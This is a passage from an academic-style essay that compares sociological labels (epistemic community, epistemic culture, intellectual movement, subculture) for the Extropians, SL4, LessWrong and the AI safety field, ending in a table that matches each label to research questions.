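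He also remarks that invisible colleges, when defined by the exchange of preprints, often fall within these subcultures and not between them. The two labels are therefore compatible. LessWrong could be a subculture that contains an invisible college, and evidence that it is a subculture would neither prove nor disprove that it contains one.

Galison is mainly interested in how subcultures co-operate. He borrowed the idea of a "trading zone" from anthropologists, who had seen peoples with very different beliefs exchange goods without agreeing on what the goods meant. In the same way, theoretical physicists and radio engineers built radar together in the Second World War. A safety researcher and an ordinary software engineer might likewise agree on a test of whether an AI model deceives its users, even though the researcher wants to prevent a catastrophe and the engineer wants to avoid a bad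 product. Wang thinks the word "safety" has a similar role in politics, where groups with different concerns can support the same measures without agreeing on a definition.

Galison's account also allows a subculture to change over time, as long as it changes slowly enough that people can still recognise it. By this standard, LessWrong remained one subculture through its decline and relaunch, because newcomers in 2023 still had to absorb principles from Yudkowsky's early posts. The Extropians and LessWrong are harder to treat as a single subculture. Some of the same people wrote for both, but the Extropians organised themselves around an optimistic view of technology, and LessWrong around rules for thinking.

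### Building a definition of "epistemic subculture"

"Epistemic subculture" is an obvious candidate for a term that covers both LessWrong's sense of belonging and its standards of argument. No sociologist seems to have defined it, so anyone who uses it should say what they mean.

Fischer describes subcultures as giving people new identities and communities, which in this case formed around an unusual interest. Galison and Knorr Cetina describe shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. Combining these ideas, we can define an epistemic subculture as a group whose members set themselves apart mainly by how they argue and form beliefs, treat these standards as part of a common identity, and have their own language, canon and meeting places.

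A chess club would not qualify, because its members meet to play chess, whatever they think about evidence. Most particle physicists would not qualify either, because their demanding standards of evidence are part of their job, and they need not build a social life around those standards.

LessWrong qualifies easily. Its users say they are "updating" when they change their minds, and speak of "inferential distance" when an explanation needs many steps. Their canon begins with the Sequences, and Han thinks it now includes a "shadow canon" of books popular in Silicon Valley, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Users also gain status through argument. One complained that writing insightful posts was the only obvious way to take part, whereas a churchgoer can just turn up. Han concludes that the community is becoming a fandom rather than a cult.

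The Extropians were a subculture, but their identity rested more on shared hopes than on a way of arguing. SL4 is an uncertain case. The shock-level scale behind its name is partly a standard of thinking, but it is unclear how much belonging to the list meant to its members.

A historian who has only an archive could read too much into jargon. Grinnell College notes that an earlier school of British researchers analysed the style of subcultures from a distance and may have misinterpreted it. Somebody who wrote "Singularitarian" in every message may have been devoted to the cause, or may have found it a convenient word. Interviews with former members would help to establish which.

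The label also does not show who influenced whom or whether knowledge grew, both of which mattered to Crane. Two people who talk about "updating" may have learned the term from each other, from Yudkowsky or from a statistics course. Han complains that rationalist bloggers cite one another in a closed circle, but people in such a circle could be improving an argument or just repeating it, and they would use the same vocabulary either way.

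The label "subculture" also covers different people from Crane's "research area". A professor who publishes on AI risk but dislikes LessWrong belongs to the research area but not the subculture, while someone who reads LessWrong only for productivity advice may belong only to the subculture.

### Which label for which question

The table applies each label's main criteria to the networks at different times. Many entries are judgements based on incomplete evidence, especially those for SL4.

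| Label and criterion | Extropians list, 1990s | SL4, 2000–2008 | LessWrong, 2009–2013 | LessWrong and AI safety, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community (Haas): recognised expertise | A few members | A few members | A small minority | Many safety researchers, few LessWrong readers |
| Epistemic community (Haas): shared beliefs about causes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Epistemic community (Haas): common policy project | No | No, the aim was to build safe AI | Little sign of one | Yes, in part of the field |
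| Epistemic culture: common ways of making and judging knowledge | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes, perhaps more than one |
| Intellectual movement: organised effort against resistance | Yes, for transhumanism | Yes, for Friendly AI | Yes, among some members | Yes, with less resistance |
| Subculture: own norms, language, identity and meeting places | Yes | Partly | Yes | LessWrong yes, AI safety as a whole doubtful |
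| Epistemic subculture: identity based on standards of argument | No | Unknown | Yes | LessWrong yes, AI safety as a whole no |

"Epistemic community" is the best label for explaining why officials listened to people worried about AI. It fits only the later period, and only those people whom officials had some reason to regard as experts. It doesn't fit SL4 in 2002, because some of the list's members gained that standing only much later.

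A study of how people decided that an argument about AI was sound should use "epistemic culture" and include a comparison group. "Intellectual movement" is better for explaining how an unpopular idea gained money, jobs and respectability. It is also the only one of these labels that fits all four columns reasonably well, partly because its criteria are so broad.

"Subculture" suits questions about why people joined, what they got out of it and why some moved across the country to be near other members. For LessWrong, "epistemic subculture" is more precise if the writer defines it.

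None of these labels helps much in finding out whether an idea passed from Hanson to Bostrom, or whether the people who worked on AI risk in separate groups kept in touch. Crane designed her concept for questions like these, and answering them requires a record of ties between particular people.
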